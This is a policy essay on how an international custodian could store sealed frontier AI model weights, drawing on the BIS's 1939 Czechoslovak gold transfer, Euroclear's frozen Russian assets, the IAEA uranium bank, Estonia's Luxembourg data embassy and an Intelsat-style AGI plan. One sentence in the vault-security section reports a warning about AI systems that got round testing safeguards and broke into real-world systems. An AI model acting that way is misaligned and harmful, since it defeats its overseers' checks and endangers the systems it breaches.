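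The US government can object strongly to foreign staff working with a model. Lutnick's order on Fable barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from the model without a licence, so he would very likely have refused to let a Chinese official work beside the weights. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that broad membership conflicts with security. They suggest that many states could join the ban while far fewer took part in the most sensitive research. That would reduce the number of possible spies, but the excluded states would have to trust the participants, and both the United States and China would insist on taking part.

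The last objection is that nobody could hold such a powerful body to account. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, told the Security Council on 23 September that sovereign nations, not a global regulator, would secure a prosperous future. He urged other countries to make their own laws, as the United States would, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said no single actor should dominate AI. They were asking for more international cooperation, but their principle also counts against a laboratory with a monopoly.

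Miotti answers in *Taking control* that private companies already make these decisions without democratic oversight, and that the consortium would build powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence of safety. The criticism of the companies is fair, but it doesn't explain who could overrule the consortium. MAGIC would set the limit for everyone else and be exempt from it. If training above the limit is dangerous because nobody knows how to control the result, an international laboratory could lose control of it too. A body that only stored weights, and had no chips to train or run them, would have much less power to abuse, mainly the power to refuse to give a model back.

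### What 22 leaders asked for

Other governments are more open to an international institution, but they have not asked for one that would hold weights. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 22 people named on it at launch were the president of the European Commission and 21 representatives of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Finland, which had two.

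The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request was for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds.

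The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the declaration at launch. India had not signed by 24 September either, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), which suggested that some of the absent governments might prefer to lead their own initiative. France led one in November, when President Macron organised a separate call on AI safety. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) lists France, Canada, Norway, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain wants to develop standards through the G20, which it will chair in 2027.

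Stubb personally prefers a UN body similar to the IAEA. He told Politico that he was keeping other options open so that people would not reject the idea just because it involved the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The body he prefers would mainly inspect what states and companies hold. It could write a standard for sealing weights and send inspectors to check the seals while every model stayed in its developer's building.

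A custodian would need much more from its members, including a secure site, legal status in the host country, rules for releasing models and the authority to refuse a powerful government's request. None of the signatories has offered any of this. The kind of institution they describe could still be a useful first step, because its inspectors would learn how to identify models and handle confidential information before any state had to give up its weights.

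### Keeping out state thieves

An international facility holding the strongest models would be an obvious target for intelligence services. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep theirs off the internet and protect it with biometric locks, cameras and patrols. Scientists would work in separate groups, undergo strict background checks and accept monitoring of their private lives, and they could go to prison for leaking secrets.

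Several of these measures depend on a state, because an international body has no police records or prisons of its own. If China vetted the Chinese staff, the Americans would have little reason to trust the results. If the host country vetted everyone, its security service could influence who worked in the vault. The body would also need a state's help to learn that an intelligence agency had bribed a guard or rented the building next door, and that agency might be the host's own.

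The paper recommends a neutral location and gives Singapore as an example because of its stability, technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China. Singapore's prime minister also signed the September call. A neutral host is less likely to steal the weights for itself or for one side, but a small country might struggle to resist pressure from a large one.

The body could depend less on the host country by using the host's police only for the streets and outer fence and its own staff inside. Every visit to the storage room could require one person from the United States, one from China and one from a third country. Each would have a strong reason to watch the others, so a thief would need accomplices from rival states. The body could also buy its drives, locks and cameras in batches and let each side take apart a random sample to look for hidden transmitters,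 so that no government would have to rely on the host's assurance that the equipment was clean.

If a thief got past all of this, the weights would still be encrypted, with the key kept elsewhere. This combination might protect a vault that only stores weights without requiring much trust in the host's security service, but nobody has tested it against a determined state.

A working laboratory would be much harder to protect than a store of encrypted weights. Its machines would hold unencrypted weights while dozens or hundreds of scientists used them, and one person with the right access could steal them. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described five levels of security for weights, the highest meant to resist the most capable states. By September 2026 the leaders' call also warned about AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world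 systems. A laboratory like MAGIC would have to prevent its own models from doing the same, a risk that encrypted models in storage do not pose.

Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, mainly to encourage different lines of research, and they accept that it would make security harder. A second storage site would protect against fire or a hostile host, but it would need its own guards and vetted staff, and another government willing to leave the contents alone.

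## Gold and reserves held abroad: the Bank for International Settlements and Euroclear

Many central banks have for generations kept part of their gold and securities in other countries, where they can sell them quickly. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves other central banks, holds such reserves under treaties that restrain its host country. Euroclear, a company in Brussels that stores securities for banks and governments, holds them under ordinary Belgian and EU law. Neither fully protected its depositors. In 1939 Germany obtained Czechoslovak gold through the BIS without any government involved breaking the treaties, and since 2022 the European Union has stopped Euroclear from returning Russia's money.

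### How the BIS got its legal protection

A custodian first needs legal personality, the capacity to own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Without it, the drives in a vault would legally belong to a member government, whose creditors or successors could claim them. The custodian also needs a founding treaty, in which its members agree what it is for and promise one another to respect it. Immunity and a host-state agreement govern its relations with the country where the vault stands.

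The BIS took 57 years to assemble the full set. In January 1930 Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan signed a convention with Switzerland at The Hague, mainly because they wanted a bank to handle Germany's First World War reparations. Some of them apparently doubted that a treaty could create a company, so Switzerland created the bank by granting it a charter with the force of Swiss law.

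According to BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019), the convention bars Switzerland from repealing, amending or adding to the bank's charter unless the other signatories agree, and the bank's statutes override any conflicting Swiss law, present or future. An international tribunal settles disputes between the bank and the Swiss government. A treaty on weights would need similar clauses for any country whose legislature could otherwise cancel the custodian's protection by passing a new law.

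Article 10 of the BIS's charter makes the bank's property and everything deposited with it "immune in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, requisition, seizure and similar measures. It also rules out bans on exporting the gold. The BIS kept gold in other central banks' vaults, so in 1936 sixteen governments signed a protocol to make clear that the same immunity covers property other institutions hold for the bank's account. A weights custodian with copies in several countries would want the same clause, though it would help only in countries that had joined the treaty.

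Switzerland and the BIS signed a full host-state agreement in 1987. It recognises the bank's international legal personality, bars Swiss officials from entering the bank's buildings without its consent, and lets the bank police the premises itself. Any data media in the bank's possession are inviolable everywhere, its couriers may carry them with the same protection as diplomatic bags, and Switzerland may not restrict their import or export. The drafters probably had magnetic tapes in mind, but the wording would also cover a drive full of model weights. The Swiss government therefore could not use an export letter to block a shipment of weights, though the agreement would not bind the US government. Estonia later obtained similar promises for the state data it stores in Luxembourg.

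Immunity from seizure belongs to the BIS, not its depositors, so a court may order the seizure of a deposit if the bank expressly agrees. The bank can also suspend a customer's access to its services on its own initiative, as it did with the Russian central bank in March 2022. A treaty on weights should bar the custodian from waiving its immunity without the depositor's consent.

### The gold that moved in March 1939

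The BIS had two accounts in London at the Bank of England, No. 2, which held gold for the National Bank of Czechoslovakia, and No. 17, which held gold for the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. On 21 March 1939, six days after German troops occupied Prague, the BIS asked the Bank of England to move about £5.6 million of gold from No. 2 to No. 17, and the Bank did so the same day, according to an internal wartime history in its archive. A small further amount followed on 22 March.

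CIBUK, a British campaign website and a weak source, puts the main transfer at 23.1 tonnes. The figure is plausible, since £5.6 million would have bought a little over 23 tonnes at the official American price of $35 an ounce and about $4.68 to the pound. CIBUK also says that German soldiers ordered the Czechoslovak bank's directors, on pain of death, to sign the transfer request. In its own history of the period, the BIS accepts that the directors made the request under duress but maintains that this emerged only later.

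Germany used the gold quickly. By 31 March it had transferred about £4 million of it to the central banks of Belgium and the Netherlands and sold the rest in London.

The Czechoslovak bank also had gold at the Bank of England in its own name. Britain restricted Czechoslovak accounts by statute later that month, and that gold stayed in London. Germany obtained the gold with the stronger legal protection because the treaties prevented Britain from blocking anything held for the BIS.

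The Bank of England's staff were fairly sure that account No. 2 was Czechoslovak and believed, without being certain, that No. 17 was German. On 22 March the Bank's governor, Montagu Norman, told senior colleagues that his French counterpart had proposed that their finance ministries protest to the president of the BIS, and that the two governors ask him not to move any Czechoslovak assets before the next BIS board meeting. Norman, a member of that board, refused both proposals. He thought it would be wrong and dangerous for the future of the BIS if board members tried to influence its president for political reasons.

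In late May the chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, asked Norman whether the Bank still held the gold. Norman replied that the Bank held gold for the BIS and did not know whether that gold belonged to the BIS or to its customers. Given what his staff already suspected, Norman was avoiding the question.

The BIS's president, the Dutch banker Johan Beyen, defended the transfer as a purely technical matter. In *Czech Gold*, a newspaper report of 31 May, he argued that Swiss law did not oblige the BIS to examine whether the Czechoslovak bank's orders were legitimate. He also said that neither the British government nor the Bank of England could stop the BIS from using gold it had deposited in London. The chancellor agreed on the second point, telling the House of Commons on 5 June, on the advice of the government's lawyers, that the 1930 and 1936 agreements barred him from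 preventing the Bank of England from carrying out the BIS's instructions.

These arguments were probably legally sound, but they left nobody with both the authority and the duty to refuse. Britain had to respect the BIS's orders, and the BIS accepted the Czechoslovak bank's orders without asking who controlled the people signing them. Norman reasonably worried that a custodian that judges its customers' politics will soon lose some customers. But the French governor had asked only for a pause until the next board meeting, which seems justified given that a foreign army was in the depositor's capital.

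According to Michalek's *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*, Czechoslovakia lost more than 45 tonnes of gold in 1939 and 1940. After the war an Allied commission recognised its claim to a share of the gold recovered from Germany, but American pressure blocked delivery. The gold physically returned only in 1982.

### The promise about wartime

Britain stopped respecting the BIS's immunity when war broke out. The Treasury believed that the full immunities did not bind it in wartime. On 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war on Germany, Norman wrote to the Treasury, pointing out that the government had signed and ratified the 1936 protocol, which implied the opposite. The Treasury nevertheless told the Bank to refuse any BIS order that seemed likely to benefit the enemy, and to consult it before acting on any order.

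In October France wanted to stop the BIS from transferring more Czechoslovak gold to Germany, this time from Amsterdam and Bern. Britain agreed in principle to have Norman and Sir Otto Niemeyer, the Bank of England director who chaired the BIS board, join a protest, although Norman had declined to do almost the same thing in March.

The British government set aside a promise that expressly covered war as soon as a war began, although most people would now sympathise with its decision. A country hosting a weights vault might do the same if it thought a sealed model could help its enemy, which is another reason to keep the decryption keys outside that country.

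The transfer also damaged the BIS. Hostility over the gold lasted through the war, and in July 1944 the Allied conference at Bretton Woods, which planned the post-war monetary system, recommended liquidating the bank as soon as possible. The bank survived, but a similar mistake might close a new custodian that had fewer supporters.

### Whose orders count after a coup or occupation

A weights custodian could do more lasting harm than a gold custodian by obeying an order like the one from Prague. A commission can recover gold and share it out, but it can't take back a model that an occupier has copied. A mistaken refusal does less damage, because the model was already sealed and the custodian can still release it unchanged a year later. The custodian should therefore wait when it doubts who is giving an order or whether that person is acting freely.

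So that the custodian could apply this rule, a state depositing a model would register which office may order the model's release, how that office is filled under the state's constitution, and a second official who must confirm the order from outside the country. The second official could be an ambassador to the custodian, as long as the ambassador's family was not within the occupier's reach.

Every release would also take a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, even when there is no crisis. In June 1939 the BIS complained that a delay over another gold transaction would be inconvenient because it had payments to make the next day. The Bank of England went ahead with the transaction without waiting for the government's lawyers, who later upheld the decision. A custodian of a sealed model can resist such pressure more easily because nobody has a payment due on it.

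During the 90 days, any member could suspend the order by presenting evidence of an occupation, a coup or threats against the person who signed it. A standing tribunal would then decide whether that person held the registered office lawfully and was free to refuse. If the tribunal found otherwise or could not tell, the model would stay sealed. Judges from a country accused of the takeover would not sit on the case.

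A government in exile should be able to block a release but not order one. If it could order one, a hostile state could recognise a convenient group of exiles and obtain the model through them. The treaty would also have to cover successful coups, since a government that has ruled for ten years will expect to control its predecessor's deposits. It could let a large majority of members, excluding any state that had helped the new government take power, recognise that government after a set period.

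These rules give other members more power over a depositor than Norman would have accepted. Those members might suspend a release on weak evidence because they wanted the model to stay where it was. The treaty could limit this abuse by giving the tribunal a deadline and forbidding the custodian from ever handing the model to anyone else, but a depositor could still lose access for a long time.

### Russia's reserves at Euroclear

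Russia's central bank has undisputed control of the country's reserves, but Euroclear may not carry out its instructions. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, foreign governments froze roughly €300 billion of Russian assets, about two-thirds of it in Europe and mostly at Euroclear, according to Reuters' *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports*.

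Russia's central bank had invested its reserves in foreign securities and kept them at Euroclear. Securities normally remain the client's property and do not appear on the depository's balance sheet. Valérie Urbain, the head of Euroclear Bank, said in an interview covered by Vedomosti's *Урбен* (2026) that these securities were short-term, so they turned into cash while sanctions blocked them. The cash went onto Euroclear's own balance sheet, along with a debt of about €185 billion to the Russian central bank.

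Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) give a larger figure, €202 billion out of a balance sheet of €241 billion. The larger figure covers all sanctioned Russian assets, so it probably includes money belonging to other Russian clients.

Euroclear has no immunity from EU law, so the EU could impose the freeze by regulation, and the authorities did not have to send anyone into its building.

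At first the freeze depended on sanctions that all member states had to renew every six months, so a single government could have ended it. On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU removed that risk with *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), which bans any transfer of the Russian central bank's assets until Russia ends the war, pays Ukraine reparations, and no longer poses a serious risk to the European economy. The European Commission must review the ban by 31 December 2026 and every year after that, but the ban does not expire if member states fail to agree.

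A week later EU leaders discussed using the money to finance a loan to Ukraine. Belgium objected because it feared legal claims and damage to financial stability. The leaders instead decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets to fund the loan, which Ukraine will repay only if it receives reparations. In a text that 25 of the 27 leaders supported, the European Council (2025) reserved the right to use the Russian assets for repayment, in accordance with EU and international law.

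The EU already takes most of the income. Euroclear earned €3.6 billion on the assets in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). Since July 2024, Euroclear has passed €8 billion to the EU to support Ukraine.

The principal was still frozen in November 2026. On 18 November the Commission proposed another loan to Ukraine of up to €45 billion, again reserving the right to repay it from Russian assets. The next day a Euroclear executive, Edwin De Pauw, told the European Parliament that he had seen no viable plan for using the assets (Kyiv Independent, *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*, 2026).

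### The arguments over legality

Russia's central bank has challenged the December regulation in the EU's General Court. According to O'Kane (2026), in *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, the bank claims that the regulation breaches the bank's property rights, its access to justice and the immunity of sovereign states, and that the governments needed unanimity to adopt it.

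EU sanctions normally require every government's agreement, but the Council based this measure on Article 122 of the EU's main treaty, which lets a majority act in an economic emergency. It reasoned that Russia would spend the money on the war and on sabotage in Europe, both of which would harm the EU's economy. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the measure is mainly foreign policy and therefore exceeds the powers that Article 122 grants. It adds that relying on Article 122 could make it harder for the EU to enforce its claim on the assets as security for the loan. The economic harm is real, but almost any major war causes some, so the Council's reasoning would let a majority take many decisions for which the treaties require unanimity.

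The dispute about immunity depends on what Russia owns. The Council maintains that the cash on Euroclear's balance sheet does not belong to the Russian central bank, which has only a claim against Euroclear, and that the regulation leaves ownership of the claim unchanged. This is a reasonable account of how bank deposits work, but owning a claim may be little comfort to a creditor who cannot collect on it. The Council also calls the freeze temporary and reversible, though Russia may never pay the reparations that would end it.

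The regulation bars courts in the EU from enforcing any Russian judgment over the freeze. The central bank may still ask a court to review whether Euroclear's refusal to pay was lawful. In May the central bank brought a second challenge, against the loan regulation, which it called a disguised use of its assets as collateral (Interfax (2026)).

Russia has been more successful in its own courts. On 15 May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay 18.17 trillion roubles (about €200 billion), according to Meduza's *Euroclear rejects Moscow ruling seeking massive damages, keeps Russian assets frozen* (2026). Euroclear lost appeals in July and October. It denies that Russian courts have jurisdiction, and in June it sued Russia's central bank in a Belgian court to block enforcement. Reuters reported that Russia might still try to seize Euroclear's property in China, the United Arab Emirates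 or Kazakhstan.

### What a freeze would mean for weights

A host could freeze a deposited model in much the same way, by forbidding the custodian to return it. The host would have the most leverage over a depositor that had followed the rules and deleted its other copies.

The EU's treatment of the interest also suggests that a host could leave the weights untouched and still profit from them by running the model, perhaps for research or to distil a smaller model from its answers. A custody treaty should therefore forbid unauthorised use as well as transfer, and say that the ban continues during any freeze.

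Russia's reserves had some protection as long as one EU government could end the freeze. They lost it when the Council found another legal basis with different voting rules. Negotiators could require the depositor's consent to any measure that affects its weights, whatever law the host relies on. The BIS convention comes close to this, since Switzerland may not even add to the bank's charter without the other signatories' consent.

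Some Ukrainian officials and campaigners want to move the Russian assets to a European public custodian. Urbain objects that Euroclear would go bankrupt if it lost the cash and still owed the debt. Hugo Dixon, who leads one campaign, has drafted a promise to reimburse any losses, but he had no concrete answer when the Kyiv Independent asked how the EU would compensate Euroclear or Belgium. A weights custodian would avoid Urbain's problem if it stored each depositor's own files and never owed anyone their value. The host country might still face the kind of retaliation Belgium fears, and could reasonably ask the other members to agree on how to share the costs before it accepted any weights.

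A freeze can also frighten other depositors. The Russian assets are less than half of one per cent of the €46 trillion that Euroclear safeguards, yet De Pauw said market participants had questioned Europe's commitment to the rule of law. A vault with models from only two or three countries would have fewer depositors to lose, but the others might ask for their models back after the first freeze.

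### Uranium that belongs to its custodian

The IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan avoids some of these disputes because the agency owns what it stores. It keeps up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the material for ordinary reactor fuel, at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk under a host-state agreement signed in August 2015. The agency bought the uranium with donated money and decides whether to sell any to a member state whose usual supply has failed. The plant operates the store, and Kazakhstan guards it and is responsible for its safety under Kazakh law. Kazakhstan also promises to respect the agency's immunities and to let the agency ship the uranium out when it wants. No outside depositor has a claim to the uranium, so an occupier could not obtain it by capturing a depositor's officials, as Germany did in Prague. To copy this arrangement for weights, the members would have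 to buy the models. They would also have to decide whether the host should supply the guards, as Kazakhstan does, or the custodian should police its own building, as the BIS does in Basel.

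## Estonia's state data in Luxembourg

A state can also rent space in another country and keep ownership of what it stores there. Estonia does this in Luxembourg, where its own servers hold copies of important government records. The arrangement is usually called a data embassy.

Estonia runs much of its government without paper, so it could hardly function if it lost its databases. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), Estonia stores state data in Luxembourg to keep data and services available if a disaster, cyberattack or power failure stops the data centres at home. Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* adds invasion, and says the invader could only be Russia.

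### What the agreement protects

The two prime ministers signed the agreement on 20 June 2017, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it that November by 58 votes to 2. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2017) contains the agreement's full text. Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in a data centre and charges rent. Estonia owns the servers and software licences, and everything it stores there counts as Estonian state archives.

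The space and the archives are inviolable, which exempts them from search, requisition and seizure by a court. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Estonia may encrypt its communications and send them by diplomatic courier, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them, including those on storage devices.

No Luxembourg official, including police, soldiers and judges, may enter the space without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. Under the agreement, approval is presumed if a fire or other emergency endangers safety and requires immediate action. Luxembourg must also protect the space against intruders, and its government told parliament that this meant meeting NATO's standards for physical security.

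The agreement gives no immunity to people. Luxembourg's police could arrest an Estonian technician on the way home from work, so the security of a vault for AI weights should not depend on a password that its local staff know.

If the two governments cannot settle a dispute, each appoints an arbitrator, and those two choose a third from another country to preside. The tribunal's decision is final. If one government stalls, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments, but only after three months, which is far longer than a host would need to copy an unencrypted model.

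Either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the servers and archives only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, it must protect them as it does its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia collects them.

The BIS had no such rule in 1939, when it acted on an order that directors in occupied Prague had signed under duress. But Luxembourg's duty to wait for a legal representative applies only after the agreement has ended, and the agreement has no test for which government is the legal one. While the agreement is in force, Estonia names its representative through diplomatic channels. An occupier that controlled the foreign ministry could try to name a new one, and Luxembourg would have to decide whether to accept the change. The United States faced a similar question after the Soviet Union annexed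 Estonia in 1940, and it continued to deal with the old republic's diplomats for half a century.

### Why diplomatic law was not enough

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 already makes an embassy's archives inviolable wherever they are. Estonia could have argued that its servers held such archives, but the convention was written for diplomatic missions with staff, and it was unclear whether a locked room of computers would qualify. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Professor Walden doubts that the convention's rules could be reliably enforced, and the article raises the question of whether a host country would treat a server rack like a consular post. Laura Kask, an Estonian lawyer, says in the article that Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question in court.

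Estonia and Luxembourg therefore wrote the protection into their own treaty. Its preamble states that the convention is not sufficient for hosting data, and Luxembourg's government told parliament that the centre is not legally an embassy. States that wanted to store sealed weights abroad would probably need a similar treaty.

They would also have to decide who makes the deposit. Minutes of a Luxembourg parliamentary committee from October 2017 record that private companies could not have the privilege Estonia was getting. OpenAI could not rent a space on Estonia's terms, so the US government would have to deposit the model on its behalf.

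The government might not need to buy the model first, because the agreement treats all data that Estonia stores in the space as Estonian archives, whoever held the rights to it before. The developer's creditors might challenge that reading in court, so a treaty on weights should state that the immunity also covers property a government stores for a company.

### How it has worked

Luxembourg planned to open the centre in early 2018. By June 2019 Estonia had begun moving its data and expected to make six more transfers by September, according to Euronews (2019). The data took up terabytes, about as much as the weights of a large AI model. Patrick Houtsch, who directed Luxembourg's government technology centre, told Euronews that the immunity was the innovative part, since Estonia could have rented ordinary cloud storage elsewhere.

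Estonia can copy some databases to its data centre in Luxembourg in real time and back up others at intervals, according to a government fact sheet, e-Estonia's *Data embassy* (2020). The centre can also run the most critical government services, as e-Estonia's *Data Embassy* explains. Luxembourg's parliament heard that the centre would have no internet connection, so any real-time copies presumably travel over a private line.

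Under the Estonian bill to approve the agreement, the servers' location would stay secret and only people cleared by Estonia would have access, according to ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg*. Secrecy makes sense for a backup that an enemy might want to destroy. A vault for weights would have to be less secret, because rival governments could not inspect it without knowing where it was.

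The arrangement appears to have run smoothly, but it has been tested little. Estonia and Luxembourg are both members of the EU and NATO, and Luxembourg has no obvious use for Estonia's records, whereas the host of a frontier AI model would be much more tempted to use it.

### Monaco's copy and Saudi Arabia's draft

Monaco opened its own data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. The embassy's guarantees also take account of the Vienna Convention. Monaco belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, so Luxembourg evidently does not limit data embassies to its allies.

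Saudi Arabia has proposed a broader scheme. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of data centre. According to Bird & Bird's *KSA*, a foreign government would operate a "private" hub with sovereign immunity. This is close to Estonia's arrangement. The regulator's announcement, CST (2025), describes the "extended" and "virtual" kinds as meant for large AI and cloud companies with customers around the world, with sovereignty and privileges suited to those customers. A developer might therefore obtain some legal protection in Saudi Arabia that Luxembourg reserves for public bodies.

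Guests would have less security in Saudi Arabia if relations worsened. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains that the Saudi Council of Ministers could end an arrangement for reasons of national security or sovereignty. The guest would then keep its privileges for an agreed period or for up to 120 days. A depositor could move a few drives in 120 days, but it would struggle to find another neutral country, negotiate a treaty and let rivals inspect the new vault, so Luxembourg's 24 months would be far more useful.

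A host country that wants to become an AI hub would gain more from a theft of the weights than a host with few chips, because it will have the hardware to run the stolen model. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to ship 18,000 advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia's public investment fund, as the first part of a plan for several hundred thousand.

The draft does not appear to have become law by mid-2026. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and a June 2026 copy of the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub* (2025) shows no later step. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) also omits the draft from a July 2026 list of new Saudi AI and data rules, but this is weaker evidence because the list may be incomplete.

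The region's wars are another drawback, because a missile could destroy a vault even if its host kept every promise. In 2026 the Saudi cabinet condemned Iranian attacks on shipping and on six nearby countries, according to Zawya's *Saudi*.

### Sealed weights in a neutral country

If the United States deposited a sealed model in Switzerland on the terms Estonia has in Luxembourg, the model would remain American property and Swiss police could not enter the vault. These terms would answer one objection to an international vault, that the depositor might never get its model back.

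It would do much less for China. Estonia can visit its servers, copy anything on them and send the copies home by diplomatic courier. The United States could do the same in Switzerland, and the rule barring Swiss officials would also bar treaty inspectors.

The treaty would therefore have to restrict the depositor's freedom. The door could have two locks, one for the American representative and one for international inspectors. Cameras and door sensors would report each opening to all treaty members, and couriers could remove a drive only after the members had received notice. The United States would still own the model but could no longer reach the deposited copy without the other members knowing.

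Notice might not give the members much time to act. A courier could fly a drive from Zurich to Washington in about nine hours, and a government that badly wanted the model might put up with the protests. The 90-day wait proposed to guard against an order like the one from Prague would also give the members more warning. Estonia could not accept such a wait for its own data because it might need the data in the first hours of a war.

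The other members would also need rights against the host. Only Estonia and Luxembourg can start arbitration under their agreement, and they can amend it whenever they both agree. If the United States persuaded Switzerland to release a model early under a similar agreement, neither would have reason to object, and China would have no standing to bring a claim. Switzerland should therefore owe its duties to every member of the treaty, and any amendment should require the consent of them all.

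### What the host still controls

Even with these changes, the vault would rely on the host for electricity. That matters a great deal to Estonia, whose servers are useful only while running. Sealed drives can be stored without power for long periods, so a power cut would mainly threaten the vault's cameras and sensors. Batteries could run the cameras and sensors for several days, and the treaty could require an immediate inspection if they stopped transmitting.

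The host could also cut the vault's communications. Luxembourg promises Estonia's centre the same priority as diplomatic missions if a major disruption interrupts its communications. The operators of a weights vault would want a similar promise for its alarm signals.

The host's soldiers could still break in and take the drives, but they could not run the files if the decryption keys were in other countries. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. A billion computers, each trying a billion billion keys a second, would take around 4 × 10^42 years to try them all.

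The host would do better to look for the key, perhaps by bribing someone who held it. Even if the owner later re-encrypted its remaining copies with a new key, the old key would still open the stolen files. The host might get that key ten years after the theft, so the keyholders would have to guard it for as long as the model was dangerous.

A second encrypted copy in another neutral country would remove most of the leverage that a seizure gives the host over an honest owner.

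A host could also abuse the emergency rule by setting off a false fire alarm, entering lawfully and hiding a device that would record the key the next time someone used it. To prevent this, the treaty should forbid anyone to decrypt weights inside the vault, and inspectors should check the seals and equipment after every emergency entry. If the members agreed to release a model, they could decrypt it elsewhere, on machines they had examined.

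### Finding a host that rivals trust

Estonia was the only party that had to trust the host, and NATO security standards reassured it. Those standards would do little to reassure China about a vault of American models. A depositor mainly worries that the host will steal or withhold its model, while the depositor's rival worries that the host will let the depositor quietly take the model back.

Encryption and a second copy largely address the depositor's worry, but they don't help the rival, which depends on the host to guard the weights and report any removal. Negotiators could therefore give the rival more say over where each model is kept. American models might go to a country that China trusted to report a removal, and Chinese models to one that the United States trusted. This may be easier than finding a single country acceptable to both.

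China may also be able to pressure a host country that it trusts, and the host might obstruct a legitimate release to please China.

### A backup leaves the original at home

Estonia sends copies of its data to Luxembourg and keeps using the originals. Extra copies make Estonia safer, whereas states that seal a model want as few copies as possible. The agreement does not require Estonia to delete anything, and Luxembourg has no right to inspect Estonian computers. On the same terms, the United States could deposit a model in Switzerland and keep running it in Virginia.

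A treaty would have to add a duty to delete the copies at home, and inspectors would find deletion no easier to verify than under any other form of custody. Storage abroad might even make deletion less likely, because a government that feared losing access to the vault would have more reason to keep a spare copy.

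## A proposal to divide the keys among nine states

To stop any single government from opening a sealed AI model, states could split the decryption key so that several governments had to cooperate. Estonia, by contrast, holds the keys to its servers in Luxembourg and can read its data at any time. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research group Forethought in January 2026, includes a split key in its plan for an organisation that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. Its author describes the plan as closer to work in progress than the group's usual publications and is sure that many of the details are wrong.

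### A satellite organisation as the model

The proposed body is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had the money and technology to build the system alone, but chose to work with partners mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union.

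The United States started with 60.1 per cent of Intelsat's votes, and limits on new members' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some European governments had to agree. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

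The members agreed on these terms within two years of the American law that started the project, partly because they called the terms interim. The allies accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate, and in 1973 the new terms capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The AGI plan has a similar clause, which requires final terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. A US government that accepted the plan could expect its allies to ask for a larger say later.

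Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a strategic technology. It is weaker evidence about sharing weights, because a member that left Intelsat could not take a copy of the satellites with it. Forethought also accepts that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did, which could make the United States less willing to share it. But the United States depends more on other countries for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make advanced chips.

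### Votes and key shares

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and votes, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, which must not attack members or train models above 10^27 FLOP without permission. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

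The United States would have at least 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone, as these would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. No major decision could therefore pass without the United States.

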